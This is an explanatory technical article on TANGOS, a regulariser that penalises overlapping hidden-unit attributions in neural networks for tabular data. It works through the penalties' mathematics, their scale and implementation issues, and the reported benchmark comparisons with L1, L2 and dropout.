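# Decorrelating neuron attributions during training: effects on generalisation and interpretability

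## What are neuron attributions, and when do they overlap?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes to fit a set of examples. Layers of simple components, called hidden units or neurons, sit between the input and the output. Several neurons can end up responding to much the same thing, and researchers have proposed training penalties that discourage this duplication. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TANGOS*, penalised hidden units that respond to the same input features. DeCov, which Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, penalises units whose outputs rise and fall together.

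Part of the motivation comes from efficient-coding theory in neuroscience, which holds that a population of nerve cells should carry complementary signals rather than many copies of one. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) cites evidence from the retina, whose output cells send the brain signals that are less correlated than the matching points in a natural scene. The paper applies the principle to artificial networks by adding a loss that penalises correlated hidden units.

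### A small network and its training

Take a network that predicts one number, say tomorrow's highest temperature, from a row of weather readings. Each reading is an input feature, written $x_1$, $x_2$ and so on. A hidden unit multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation:

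$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so a unit is either on or off for a given input. A row of units makes a hidden layer. The next layer takes these activations as inputs, and the output layer combines the last set into a prediction. In a fully connected network, which Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, treat as a core component of the field, every unit receives every number from the layer before, so the layout doesn't divide the features among units. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, do divide them, because each unit receives only one patch of the picture.

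Training lowers the training loss, an error measure averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent does this in many small steps, each of which moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For numerical targets, the usual measure is the mean squared error, the average of $(y - f(x))^2$, where $y$ is the true value and $f(x)$ is the prediction. For classification, it is the negative log-likelihood, which for each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average loss a lot.

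A model may reach a low training loss just by memorising noise. *Weight Decay*, a page of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, demonstrates this overfitting on artificial data with 200 features, 300 training examples and noisy targets. Because of the noise, even the true weights would give an expected loss of 0.5 (the page uses half the squared error). A model that ignores the features and always outputs the same constant would score 1.5. A linear model with no weight penalty reached a training loss between 0.2 and 0.3, well below what the noise should allow. Its loss on 1,000 fresh examples fell to a minimum of 0.8 to 1.0 after two or three passes through the training data, then rose, typically to between 1.1 and 1.9.

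Held-out error is a model's error on data that played no part in training it or in choosing its settings. Practitioners therefore fit the weights on training examples, use validation examples to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty, and keep a separate test set for the final score. Some studies instead report the gap between training and validation performance, as Cogswell and colleagues do to measure overfitting. That gap can shrink merely because the model fits its training data less well, so a lower held-out error is stronger evidence of better generalisation. Duarte and colleagues note that very large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data accurately.

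Regularisation is any measure against overfitting. L2 regularisation, also called weight decay, adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, multiplied by a constant that sets the penalty's strength. L1 regularisation uses the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. The L2 penalty tends to make all weights small but nonzero, while L1 sets many of them to exactly zero. *Weight Decay* illustrates the L2 penalty with two thermometers side by side. Weights of (1, 1) and (501, −499) give nearly the same prediction as long as the two readings agree, but the squared weights sum to 2 for the first pair and 500,002 for the second, so even a tiny penalty rules out the second.

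Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, which makes it harder for the network to depend on particular combinations of units. Early stopping halts training when the validation loss stops falling. In the 200-feature demonstration, an L2 penalty brought the final validation loss to roughly 0.75 to 1.05. This was only slightly better than the unpenalised model's lowest validation loss, but the penalised model's loss stayed low however long training continued.

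### The attribution of a hidden unit

An attribution measures how strongly one input feature affects some quantity that the network computes. For hidden unit $i$ and feature $j$, the simplest choice is the derivative of the activation with respect to the feature:

$$a^i_j(x) = \frac{\partial h_i(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

Jeffares and colleagues interpret this number through a first-order Taylor expansion. If $x_j$ goes up by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the activation changes by about $\varepsilon \, a^i_j(x)$, with an error of order $\varepsilon^2$. An attribution of 3 means raising the feature by 0.01 raises the activation by about 0.03. The unit's attribution vector, $a^i(x)$, lists the attributions for all features.

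This interpretation holds only for small changes. A unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ has an attribution of 0 at $x_1 = 0.5$, because the unit is off there and a small change leaves it off. But at $x_1 = 2$ its activation is 1, so a zero attribution on one input doesn't prove that the feature is irrelevant to the unit.

The term "attribution" is used for several different quantities. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a software library for interpreting networks, distinguishes the effect of input features on the model's output, of hidden neurons on the output, and of input features on a hidden neuron. It calls only the last "neuron attribution", and this is also what TANGOS penalises. Much other work is about the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), for instance, defines the problem as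 finding how much each input feature contributes to a chosen output. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) defines a hybrid called conductance, the share of the output's attribution that flows through a given hidden neuron. Conductance depends both on what the neuron responds to and on what later layers do with it.

If the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden activations, $f = \sum_k \alpha_k h_k$, then the output's attribution to feature $j$ is the same weighted sum of the units' attributions, $\sum_k \alpha_k a^k_j$. Terms in that sum can cancel, so a feature with no effect on the output may still have strong effects on individual units.

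### Three kinds of redundancy

Attribution overlap compares two units on a single input. It is the absolute cosine similarity of their attribution vectors:

$$\frac{|a^i(x) \cdot a^j(x)|}{\|a^i(x)\| \, \|a^j(x)\|}.$$

The overlap ranges from 0, for vectors at right angles, to 1, for vectors along the same line. Because of the absolute value, a cosine of −0.67 counts as an overlap of 0.67. Some papers call this quantity attribution correlation. Two units can have an overlap of 0 and still respond to the same features. For example, attributions of (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but both units respond equally strongly to both features.

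Activation covariance needs a whole set of examples. For $N$ examples, with $\mu_i$ the average activation of unit $i$, it is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} (h_i^n - \mu_i)(h_j^n - \mu_j).$$

Cogswell and colleagues call two units redundant if they vary together, and note that covariance captures only linear redundancy. Covariance also grows with the size of the activations. Dividing it by the two units' standard deviations removes that dependence and gives the ordinary correlation.

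Weight similarity can be computed without data. In *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks?*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2020) take the absolute cosine similarity between the incoming weight vectors of two units and average it over all pairs in a layer. They call the result weight correlation, although it doesn't measure correlation across examples.

### A two-feature example

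Suppose there are two input features, each with variance 1, and that their covariance is 0.9, as it might be for two neighbouring thermometers after rescaling. To keep the arithmetic plain, leave out the bias and the ReLU, so that a unit computes $h = w \cdot x$. The attribution vector of such a unit is its weight vector, on every input. For two units with weights $u$ and $v$, the activation covariance works out as

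$$u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + 0.9\,(u_1 v_2 + u_2 v_1).$$

Suppose one unit has weights (1, 0) and the other has weights (0, 1). Each copies a different feature, so their attribution overlap is 0. Their activation covariance is still 0.9 because the two features vary together.

If the weights (0, 1) are changed to (−0.9, 1), the altered unit computes $x_2 - 0.9x_1$, which is what remains of $x_2$ after subtracting its linear prediction from $x_1$. Its covariance with the unit that copies $x_1$ is −0.9 + 0.9 = 0. But both units now respond to $x_1$, and their overlap is $0.9/\sqrt{1.81}$, or about 0.67.

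| Weights of the two units | Attribution overlap | Activation covariance | Weight similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (−0.9, 1) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

A penalty on activation covariance would discourage the arrangement in which each unit copies one feature, but not the other arrangement. A penalty on attribution overlap would do the opposite. The penalties differ because the two features are correlated, as many columns in real tabular data are. If the features were uncorrelated, the formula above would reduce to $u \cdot v$, and overlap and covariance would reach zero together.

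Overlap also depends on the features' units of measurement. If $x_1$ is recorded in a unit ten times smaller, its values grow tenfold and the matching weights shrink tenfold. The attributions (1, 0) and (−0.9, 1) become (0.1, 0) and (−0.09, 1), and the overlap drops from 0.67 to 0.09, although the two neurons' activations don't change. Overlap therefore means little unless the features share a sensible scale. Jeffares and colleagues standardised their features to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

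Both arrangements can also produce the same predictions. Suppose the right answer is $x_2$. An output layer can take it directly from the unit with weights (0, 1), or it can add 0.9 times $x_1$ to $x_2 - 0.9x_1$. The output's attribution is (0, 1) in both cases, and the predictions and held-out error are identical. Overlap is a property of a network's internal arrangement, so a penalty on it can change held-out error only by changing the function the network learns.

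### How the ReLU makes attributions depend on the input

In the table, weight similarity and attribution overlap agree because the units are linear and receive the input features directly. This agreement disappears in a network with ReLUs and more than one layer.

The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For a unit in the first hidden layer, the attribution is therefore its weight vector on inputs that switch it on and zero on all others. For a deeper unit, the attribution sums the effects along every chain of active units back to the input, so it can change whenever one of those units switches. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) uses the term activation pattern for which hidden units are on and off, and notes that the network has a constant slope over all inputs that share a pattern. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised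 Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes these sets of inputs as convex polytopes, flat-sided regions that together fill the input space. Attributions are constant within each region and can change abruptly at its boundaries.

A small case shows how large the jump can be. Let the first hidden layer contain three units:

$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \quad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \quad g_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2).$$

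The overlap between two units' attributions can change with the input even when the weights are fixed. For example, two units in the second layer compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_1 + 3g_3)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_2 + 3g_3)$. Their incoming weights are (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), which have a similarity of 0.9. On the input (1, 1), $g_3$ is off, so the attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the overlap is 0. On the input (−1, −1), only $g_3$ is on, so both attributions are (−3, −3) and the overlap is 1.

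Dissimilar weights don't guarantee low overlap either. If two first-layer units are exact copies, second-layer units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a weight similarity of 0 but an overlap of 1 on every input that turns them on. Measuring overlap in a trained network requires averaging over many inputs, and the result depends on those inputs as well as on the network. When a unit is off, its attribution vector is all zeros and the cosine is undefined, so any calculation needs a convention for that case.

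Cogswell and colleagues saw overfitting and activation covariance fall together, and asked whether the link was causal. The same question applies to attribution overlap, so experiments need to test whether penalising it lowers held-out error, and by more than L1, L2 or dropout would. Interpretability needs separate evidence, because a network can predict well while nobody understands its parts. That evidence would have to show whether a person can more easily work out what a hidden unit does once its attributions differ from those of its neighbours.

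## How does a training penalty on overlapping attributions work?

TANGOS adds two penalties to the training loss. The specialisation penalty shrinks each hidden unit's attributions, and the orthogonalisation penalty reduces the attribution overlap between pairs of units. Jeffares and colleagues took the idea from sensory neurons, which respond to a narrow range of stimuli. They hypothesised that hidden units would generalise better if each depended on fewer features.

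### The two penalties

Training works through the data in small batches. For a batch of $B$ examples and a layer of $n$ hidden units, the specialisation penalty is the average L1 norm of the attribution vectors, where the L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|a^i(x_b)\|_1.$$

The orthogonalisation penalty is the average overlap over all $C = n(n-1)/2$ pairs of units:

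$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|a^i(x_b)\cdot a^j(x_b)|}{\|a^i(x_b)\|_2\,\|a^j(x_b)\|_2}.$$

Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction loss and the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each penalty. Neither penalty uses the target $y$. In their main experiments, Jeffares and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 100 for $\lambda_1$ and 0.1 and 1 for $\lambda_2$, and kept the combination with the lowest validation error.

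These weights multiply quantities of very different sizes. Overlap never exceeds 1, so with these settings the orthogonalisation term adds at most 1 to the loss. The specialisation term has no upper limit. If the average L1 norm is 3, a $\lambda_1$ of 100 adds 300 to the loss. By comparison, the mean squared errors of the trained TANGOS networks were below 1.3 on all ten regression datasets. With a weight that large, the attributions have to fall by orders of magnitude before the prediction error contributes much to the total.

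### Differentiating through a gradient

Ordinary training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. TANGOS needs another differentiation first, because the attributions are themselves derivatives, taken with respect to the input. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch, run the network on it and compute the prediction loss.
2. For each example, compute the Jacobian of the hidden layer, a table with one row per unit and one column per input feature. Each row is a unit's attribution vector.
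3. Compute the two penalties from these rows and add them, with their weights, to the prediction loss.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights and move the weights a small step downhill.

The paper's pseudocode prints the final update with a plus sign, which would increase the loss, so a working implementation has to subtract.

Step 4 differentiates through the result of step 2, so it needs mixed second derivatives $\partial^2 h/\partial\theta\,\partial x$, where $\theta$ is any weight. For example, suppose a first-layer unit computes $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$ and a second-layer unit computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(vg)$, with $w$ and $v$ positive and both units on. Then $h = v(wx+b)$, and the attribution of $h$ to $x$ is $vw$. The derivative of this attribution is $v$ with respect to $w$, and $w$ with respect to $v$. With $w = 3$, $v = 2$, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and a step size of 0.01,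 the specialisation penalty alone moves $w$ to 2.98 and $v$ to 1.97, which reduces the attribution from 6 to about 5.87.

The derivative with respect to the bias $b$ is zero, because the bias affects the attribution only by determining whether the unit is on, and a small change in the bias almost never changes that. In a ReLU network, the two penalties therefore directly change the weights but not the biases, which only the prediction loss changes directly. A unit that is off for an example also gets no gradient from the penalties on that example.

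Automatic differentiation software can handle the nested derivative as long as it records the first differentiation along with the rest of the computation. In *How to Penalize Norm of End-to-End Jacobian*, a PyTorch forum discussion, a user wanted to copy the input several times to get several rows of the Jacobian at once. The user was advised to make the copies before running the network, because the outputs have to depend on them.

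The technique is older than TANGOS. Drucker and Le Cun introduced it in 1992 as double backpropagation, which penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a squared error $(y-f)^2$, that gradient is $2(f-y)\,\partial f/\partial x$, which is the output's attribution multiplied by twice the prediction error. They wanted to make the network less sensitive to small changes in the input. Ross and colleagues later tried an L1 penalty on input gradients to make them sparse.

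Erion and colleagues (2021) generalised the approach to attribution priors, which are penalties that encode a modeller's beliefs about how attributions should behave, such as that neighbouring pixels in an image should usually matter to a similar degree. The project's code, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Attribution Priors*, applies these penalties to expected gradients, an attribution method that can be used in a training loss because it is differentiable.

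These penalties all apply to the model's output, so they can't distinguish the two arrangements in the thermometer example, whose output attributions were identical. TANGOS can, because it penalises the attributions of hidden units. Jeffares and colleagues describe their method as the first to regularise these attributions. That seems too broad, because Rifai and colleagues' 2011 contractive autoencoder, which the TANGOS paper cites, already penalised the squared derivatives of a hidden layer with respect to its input. The comparison between pairs of units is more original.

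### Sampling pairs of units

The number of pairs grows with the square of the layer's width. Ten units form 45 pairs, and 256 units form 32,640. To avoid computing the overlap for every pair, Jeffares and colleagues sampled 50 random pairs per input and averaged their overlaps. This estimate is unbiased, and its noise depends more on the number of sampled pairs than on the layer's width. If overlaps within a layer have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 50 pairs has a standard error of about 0.03.

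Sampling saves no computation in the narrowest networks. The paper gives the width of its benchmark layers as $d_H + 1$, but it also uses $d_H$ for the width itself, so the intended width is probably one more than the number of input features. In that case, the networks for datasets with nine features had ten units per layer, and 50 draws exceed the 45 distinct pairs.

The penalty's effect on training time was measured on a dataset about the build-up of chemicals in living tissue, with 45 features and 779 examples, and each run was repeated with ten random seeds. Time per pass through the data rose linearly with the number of sampled pairs, and very low sampling rates still gave good validation performance. With 50 pairs, the paper reports that widening the last hidden layer increased runtime by only a small percentage, though it plots the timings without giving figures. The comparison was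 with a more heavily optimised implementation of L2, so the overhead could probably be reduced further.

Sampling removes only the quadratic part of the computation, because the specialisation penalty still needs every unit's attributions and therefore the full Jacobian. For 256 units, 45 features and a batch of 128, the Jacobian has about 1.5 million entries. The paper treats the time to compute it as constant, which can hold only while the hardware can compute all the rows in parallel.

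The documentation for DeepTab, a software library for tabular data with its own version of TANGOS, warns that the penalty can take substantially more computation than an ordinary training pass, and recommends smaller batches if memory or speed becomes a problem. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that a related family of methods, explicit penalties on curvature, made training about four times slower. This figure is only a rough guide to TANGOS, because those penalties usually require two derivatives with respect to the input, while TANGOS requires one with respect to the input and one with respect to the weights.

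Anyone who moves between implementations also has to retune the weights. In DeepTab's source code, the number of sampled pairs is a fraction of the batch size, and every example in the batch shares the same pairs. The code sums the overlap over both pairs and examples, then divides by that fraction and the batch size, so the term equals the average overlap multiplied by the batch size. The specialisation term has an extra division by the number of features. With a batch of 128, DeepTab's default $\lambda_2$ of 0.1 therefore corresponds to 12.8 in the paper's formula. With 45 features, its default $\lambda_1$ of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.01.

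### Zero overlap with shared features

Jeffares and colleagues want different neurons to attend to non-overlapping subsets of the input features. Their orthogonalisation penalty doesn't quite measure this, because perpendicular attributions can share features, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. Suppose three units have the following attributions on some input:

- A: (2, 0, 1)
- B: (0, 3, 0)
- C: (1, 0, −2)

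B uses only the second feature, while A and C both use the first and third. Yet the inner product of A and C is $2\cdot1 + 1\cdot(-2) = 0$, because the two contributions cancel. If the penalty takes the absolute value of this inner product, A and C have no overlap. If it takes the absolute value of each entry first, the inner product becomes $2\cdot1 + 1\cdot2 = 4$, and the overlap is 4 divided by the product of the lengths, $\sqrt5\cdot\sqrt5 = 5$, which is 0.8.

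| Pair | Absolute value of the inner product | Absolute value of each entry |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.8 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.27 |

DeepTab computes the signed cosine for each example and then takes its absolute value, so A, B and C incur no orthogonalisation penalty. Taking the absolute value of each entry before computing the cosine would give a measure that reaches zero only when no two units share a feature, which is what "non-overlapping" suggests.

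The gradient of the actual penalty can even make a unit use more features. Write $c$ for the cosine between two attribution vectors $u$ and $v$. Then

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial u} = \frac{1}{\|u\|}\left(\frac{v}{\|v\|} - c\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right).$$

This vector is at right angles to $u$, so a small step turns the attribution without changing its length much. Take $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, whose overlap is 0.6. If these are active first-layer units, their attributions are their weights, and a gradient step of 0.1 on both gives roughly $(1, -0.08)$ and $(0.54, 0.85)$. The overlap falls to 0.47, but the first unit, which did not respond to the second feature before, now responds to it negatively.

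The specialisation penalty, by contrast, favours vectors that concentrate on fewer features, because these have a lower L1 norm for a given length. A and C each have an L1 norm of 3. Changing them to $(\sqrt5, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, \sqrt5)$ keeps their lengths and their zero overlap but lowers each L1 norm to about 2.24. Together, the penalties favour units that use separate features, but they don't guarantee this, because the prediction loss may favour mixtures and a unit may use different features on different inputs.

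The gradient also vanishes when two attributions point in exactly the same direction, because then $c = 1$ and the two terms in the bracket cancel. Random starting weights normally prevent exact copies, but the orthogonalisation penalty pushes near-copies apart only weakly, even though they overlap the most. At an overlap of 0.99, the gradient is about a seventh as strong as it is near zero overlap.

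### The missing scale

The L1 norm falls when attributions become sparser, and also when they merely become smaller. A ReLU network can make them smaller at no cost to its predictions. For any positive number $c$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x + b}{c}\right) = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b).$$

Dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ therefore divides its activation by $c$. Multiplying its outgoing weights by $c$ restores its original contribution to the next layer, so the network's predictions don't change, but the unit's attributions become $c$ times smaller. If $c = 10$ for A, B and C, the specialisation penalty drops from 3 to 0.3, although each unit still uses the same features in the same proportions. The overlaps don't change either, because the cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths.

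The penalty can get arbitrarily close to zero this way. The prediction loss is constant along this direction, so it can't stop the drift, and something else has to fix the scale. A limited number of training steps can do it, and Jeffares and colleagues stopped training after 30 passes without improvement or 200 passes in total. An L2 penalty can also do it, because it increases as the outgoing weights grow. Jeffares and colleagues included one, with weight 0.001, in their demonstration on images of handwritten digits.

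An L2 penalty of that size still leaves a good deal of room. Consider one unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1, a $\lambda_1$ of 1 and an L2 weight of 0.001. After rescaling by $c$, the two penalties add up to

$$\frac{1}{c} + 0.001\left(\frac{1}{c^2} + c^2\right),$$

which is lowest at a $c$ of about 7.9. The attribution shrinks roughly eightfold before L2 halts it, and the function is still the same.

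A low specialisation loss is therefore weak evidence that units have become more specialised. A measure unaffected by rescaling would be better, such as the L1 norm divided by the L2 norm (the ordinary length). This ratio is 1 for B, which uses a single feature, and 1.34 for A and C.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested for this problem in a different setting. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations inside a language model as a longer list of numbers, few of which are nonzero for any given input. The paper added an L1 penalty on the Jacobian from the list at a layer's input to the list at its output, so that each output number depends on few input numbers. To check whether the Jacobian's entries had only shrunk, it compared several norms that weight large and small entries differently. Pure shrinkage would lower all of them at the same rate. The Jacobians shrank slightly, but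 most of the effect was an increase in sparsity. The paper also rescaled its example Jacobians to equal length before comparing them with Jacobians from ordinary sparse autoencoders. The same checks would work for TANGOS.

### More units than features

The orthogonalisation penalty cannot remove all overlap when more than $d$ units are active for an input with $d$ features. Each unit's attribution vector has one entry per input feature, and at most $d$ nonzero vectors can all be at right angles to one another in $d$ dimensions.

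The Welch bound says by how much. Take $n$ attribution vectors, scale each to length 1, and arrange all their cosines in an $n \times n$ table. The diagonal entries are 1, so the eigenvalues of this matrix add up to $n$, and at most $d$ of them are nonzero. The squared eigenvalues must then add up to at least $n^2/d$, and this sum equals the sum of all the squared cosines. Subtracting the $n$ diagonal entries and dividing by the remaining $n(n-1)$ gives

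$$\text{mean squared cosine} \;\geq\; \frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}.$$

The bound is about 0.01 for 10 units on 9 features, so the units can be almost perpendicular, but it rises to about 0.11 for 256 units. Random directions in nine dimensions already have a mean squared cosine of 1/9, or about 0.11, so training can barely improve the wide layer by this measure.

TANGOS penalises the absolute cosine instead of its square, which can favour duplicate units over evenly spread ones. With three units and two features, if the units' directions are evenly spread, 60 degrees apart, every pair has an absolute cosine of 0.5, so the mean overlap is 0.5. If two of the units share one direction and the third is perpendicular to them, the overlaps are 1, 0 and 0, with a lower mean of 0.33. Squared cosines reverse the order, with a mean of 0.25 for the even spread and 0.33 for the duplicates.

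The same thing happens in wider layers. An absolute cosine is never smaller than its square, and the two are equal only at 0 and 1. The Welch bound therefore also applies to the mean overlap, and a layer can reach it only if every pair of units is perpendicular or parallel. For 256 units on 9 features, the best arrangement is nine perpendicular directions with 28 or 29 units on each, which gives a mean overlap of about 0.11, compared with 0.27 for random directions. In a layer much wider than the input, fully minimising a penalty meant to reduce duplication would sort the units into groups with the same attribution direction.

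Units in such a group aren't necessarily redundant. Two first-layer units that both respond only to temperature can have different biases, so that one turns on at 10 degrees and the other at 25. The sum of many such units can approximate a curved relationship between temperature and the prediction. If every unit used a single feature, a network with one hidden layer would be a sum of curves, one per feature, and couldn't represent interactions, such as heat mattering more when the air is humid. Where interactions matter, the prediction loss would push training away from this outcome.

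A layer can also avoid the limit by keeping most of its units off. The limit applies only to units with nonzero attributions on a given input, and a different set can be on for each input. DeepTab's code assigns an overlap of zero to any pair in which one unit is off, so a layer of 256 units with only nine on at a time could have no measured overlap. The penalties can't directly push a unit across its threshold, so this pattern would have to result from the combined effect of many weight changes.

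This matters more in some architectures than in others. If Jeffares and colleagues' benchmark layers each had one more unit than the number of features, the bound was close to zero in all of them. DeepTab's default network has 32 units in its last hidden layer, which raises the bound to about 0.08 when there are nine features.

### Penalties in other architectures

TANGOS mainly targets fully connected networks for tabular data, but its penalties need only a differentiable hidden layer. Jeffares and colleagues also applied them to a transformer designed for tabular data. They used default weights of 1 for specialisation and 0.01 for orthogonalisation; the latter is a tenth of the smallest orthogonalisation weight in their main experiments.

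*Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2024) used both penalties in a model that learns a checklist. Each item on the list is a learned concept that a small network extracts from the input signal, and the penalties apply to the gradients of these concepts with respect to that signal. The authors increased the penalty weights gradually to make training more stable. They describe their pairwise term as an inner product of attributions, without the division by length used in a cosine. Dividing all the attributions by 10 would divide the inner product by 100, so this version of the pairwise penalty is also sensitive to scale.

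Other methods use attributions to act on how a network's output depends on its hidden features, whereas TANGOS acts on how those features depend on the input. *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) computes how strongly each hidden feature of an image classifier affects the score of a class, and uses the resulting map to guide a form of dropout. It uses hidden features rather than pixels partly because the gradients are faster to compute, as they pass through only the later part of the network.

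## Does it lower held-out error more than L1, L2 and dropout?

In Jeffares and colleagues' tests on 20 small tabular datasets, TANGOS had lower held-out error on average than L1, L2 or dropout, though most of the margins were small. In a later independent comparison on 300 datasets, TANGOS did slightly worse than an ordinary network with carefully tuned settings.

### The 20-dataset comparison

Jeffares and colleagues used ten regression and ten classification datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning data. To save computation, they cut five of the regression datasets to their first 1,000 rows, which left every dataset with between 270 and 1,000 rows. If a dataset is sorted, by date for instance, those rows may not be typical of the rest.

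The experiments used 20% of each dataset for the final test and the rest for five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and validates on each in turn. Every network had two small hidden layers of ReLU units and was trained with early stopping. The comparison methods were L1, L2, dropout, batch normalisation (which rescales activations within each batch), random noise added to the inputs, and mixup (which trains on weighted averages of pairs of examples). A baseline network used none of these.

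For each dataset, they ranked the eight methods from 1 (lowest test error) to 8. The averages were:

| Method | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| TANGOS | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| L2 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| L1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Dropout | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Batch normalisation | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Input noise | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Mixup | 7.1 | 5.2 |

TANGOS came first on ten of the 20 datasets and second on another six. The differences in error, which ranks don't show, varied a lot in size. The next table gives the test errors on eight datasets, as mean squared error for the first four and negative log-likelihood for the others.

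| Dataset | Baseline | L1 | L2 | Dropout | TANGOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioconcentration | 0.323 | 0.263 | 0.277 | 0.282 | **0.244** |
| Boston housing | 0.192 | 0.197 | 0.183 | 0.209 | **0.166** |
| Forest fires | 1.274 | 1.280 | 1.274 | **1.266** | 1.276 |
| Abalone | 0.345 | 0.319 | 0.332 | **0.312** | 0.325 |
| Credit | 0.464 | 0.405 | 0.402 | 0.456 | **0.369** |
| University entrance | 1.040 | 1.040 | 1.042 | 1.058 | **0.974** |
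| Thoracic surgery | 0.700 | 0.506 | **0.500** | 0.714 | 0.513 |
| Soybean | 0.606 | **0.238** | 0.382 | 0.567 | 0.371 |

TANGOS did no better than the baseline on the forest-fire data. It fell furthest behind on the soybean data, where L1 reached a much lower loss. That dataset has 484 features for 683 rows, so it may suit L1, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

Across all 20 datasets, the median reduction in error relative to L2 was modest, at about 4% for regression and 2% for classification.

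### Testing the difference

With only ten datasets of each kind, a better average rank could be luck. Jeffares and colleagues therefore ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test against L2, the strongest rival by average rank. The test goes as follows:

1. On each dataset, subtract TANGOS's error from L2's.
2. Rank the ten differences by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to 10 for the largest.
3. Add up the ranks of the datasets where TANGOS won, and separately those where it lost.

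The two sums always add up to 55, so two equally good methods would get about 27.5 each. In regression, TANGOS lost to L2 only on the forest-fire data, by 0.002, and on a dataset of Facebook posts, by 0.003. These were the two smallest differences, so the ranks of TANGOS's losses add up to 3 and those of its wins add up to 52. If each dataset were equally likely to favour either method, all 1,024 patterns of wins and losses would be equally likely. Only five give TANGOS's losses a sum of 3 or less, so the exact probability is about 0.005. The published p-value of 0.006 matches the usual normal approximation.

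In classification, TANGOS did worse on the cervical-cancer data by 0.001 and on the thoracic-surgery data by 0.013. The signed-rank sums are 46.5 and 8.5, and the published p-value is 0.026.

Both tests are one-tailed, so only results in TANGOS's favour count as evidence of a difference. Two-tailed tests, which allow for either method being better, would double the p-values to about 0.012 and 0.052. The classification result would then narrowly miss the conventional 0.05 threshold.

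The paper has no such tests against L1 or dropout, but its table of results contains the numbers for them. Here are the one-tailed p-values from the same normal approximation, with the number of datasets on which TANGOS won:

| Opponent | Regression wins | p | Classification wins | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 8 of 10 | 0.006 | 8 of 10 | 0.026 |
| L1 | 9 of 10 | 0.008 | 7 of 10 | 0.11 |
| Dropout | 8 of 10 | 0.018 | 10 of 10 | 0.003 |

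The evidence that TANGOS beats L1 in classification is weak, mainly because of the soybean data. L1 has a slightly worse average rank than L2, but the signed-rank test also accounts for the size of each win or loss.

The test ranks raw differences in error, which gives more weight to datasets with large errors. A gap of 0.118 on the tumour data, where the losses are around 1.5, gets the top rank, though it is only a 7% improvement. The Facebook gap of 0.003 gets almost the lowest rank, though TANGOS's error there is 10% higher than L2's. Ranking percentage differences instead changes the p-values against L2 to about 0.037 for regression and 0.014 for classification. TANGOS still comes out ahead, but the evidence for regression is weaker than with raw differences, which gave a p-value of 0.006.

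### Variation between training runs

A network's test error also depends on the random seed, which determines its starting weights and the order of the training examples. Jeffares and colleagues trained every model ten times with different seeds and reported the resulting uncertainty in test error. On Boston housing, TANGOS's test error was 0.017 lower than L2's, but that gap is smaller than the uncertainty for either method (0.028 for TANGOS and 0.029 for L2).

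On 15 of the 20 datasets, the gap between TANGOS and L2 is smaller than their combined uncertainty (the square root of the sum of their squared uncertainties). The gap is larger on the other five. TANGOS did better on the bioconcentration, credit, tumour and university-entrance data, and L2 did better on the thoracic-surgery data.

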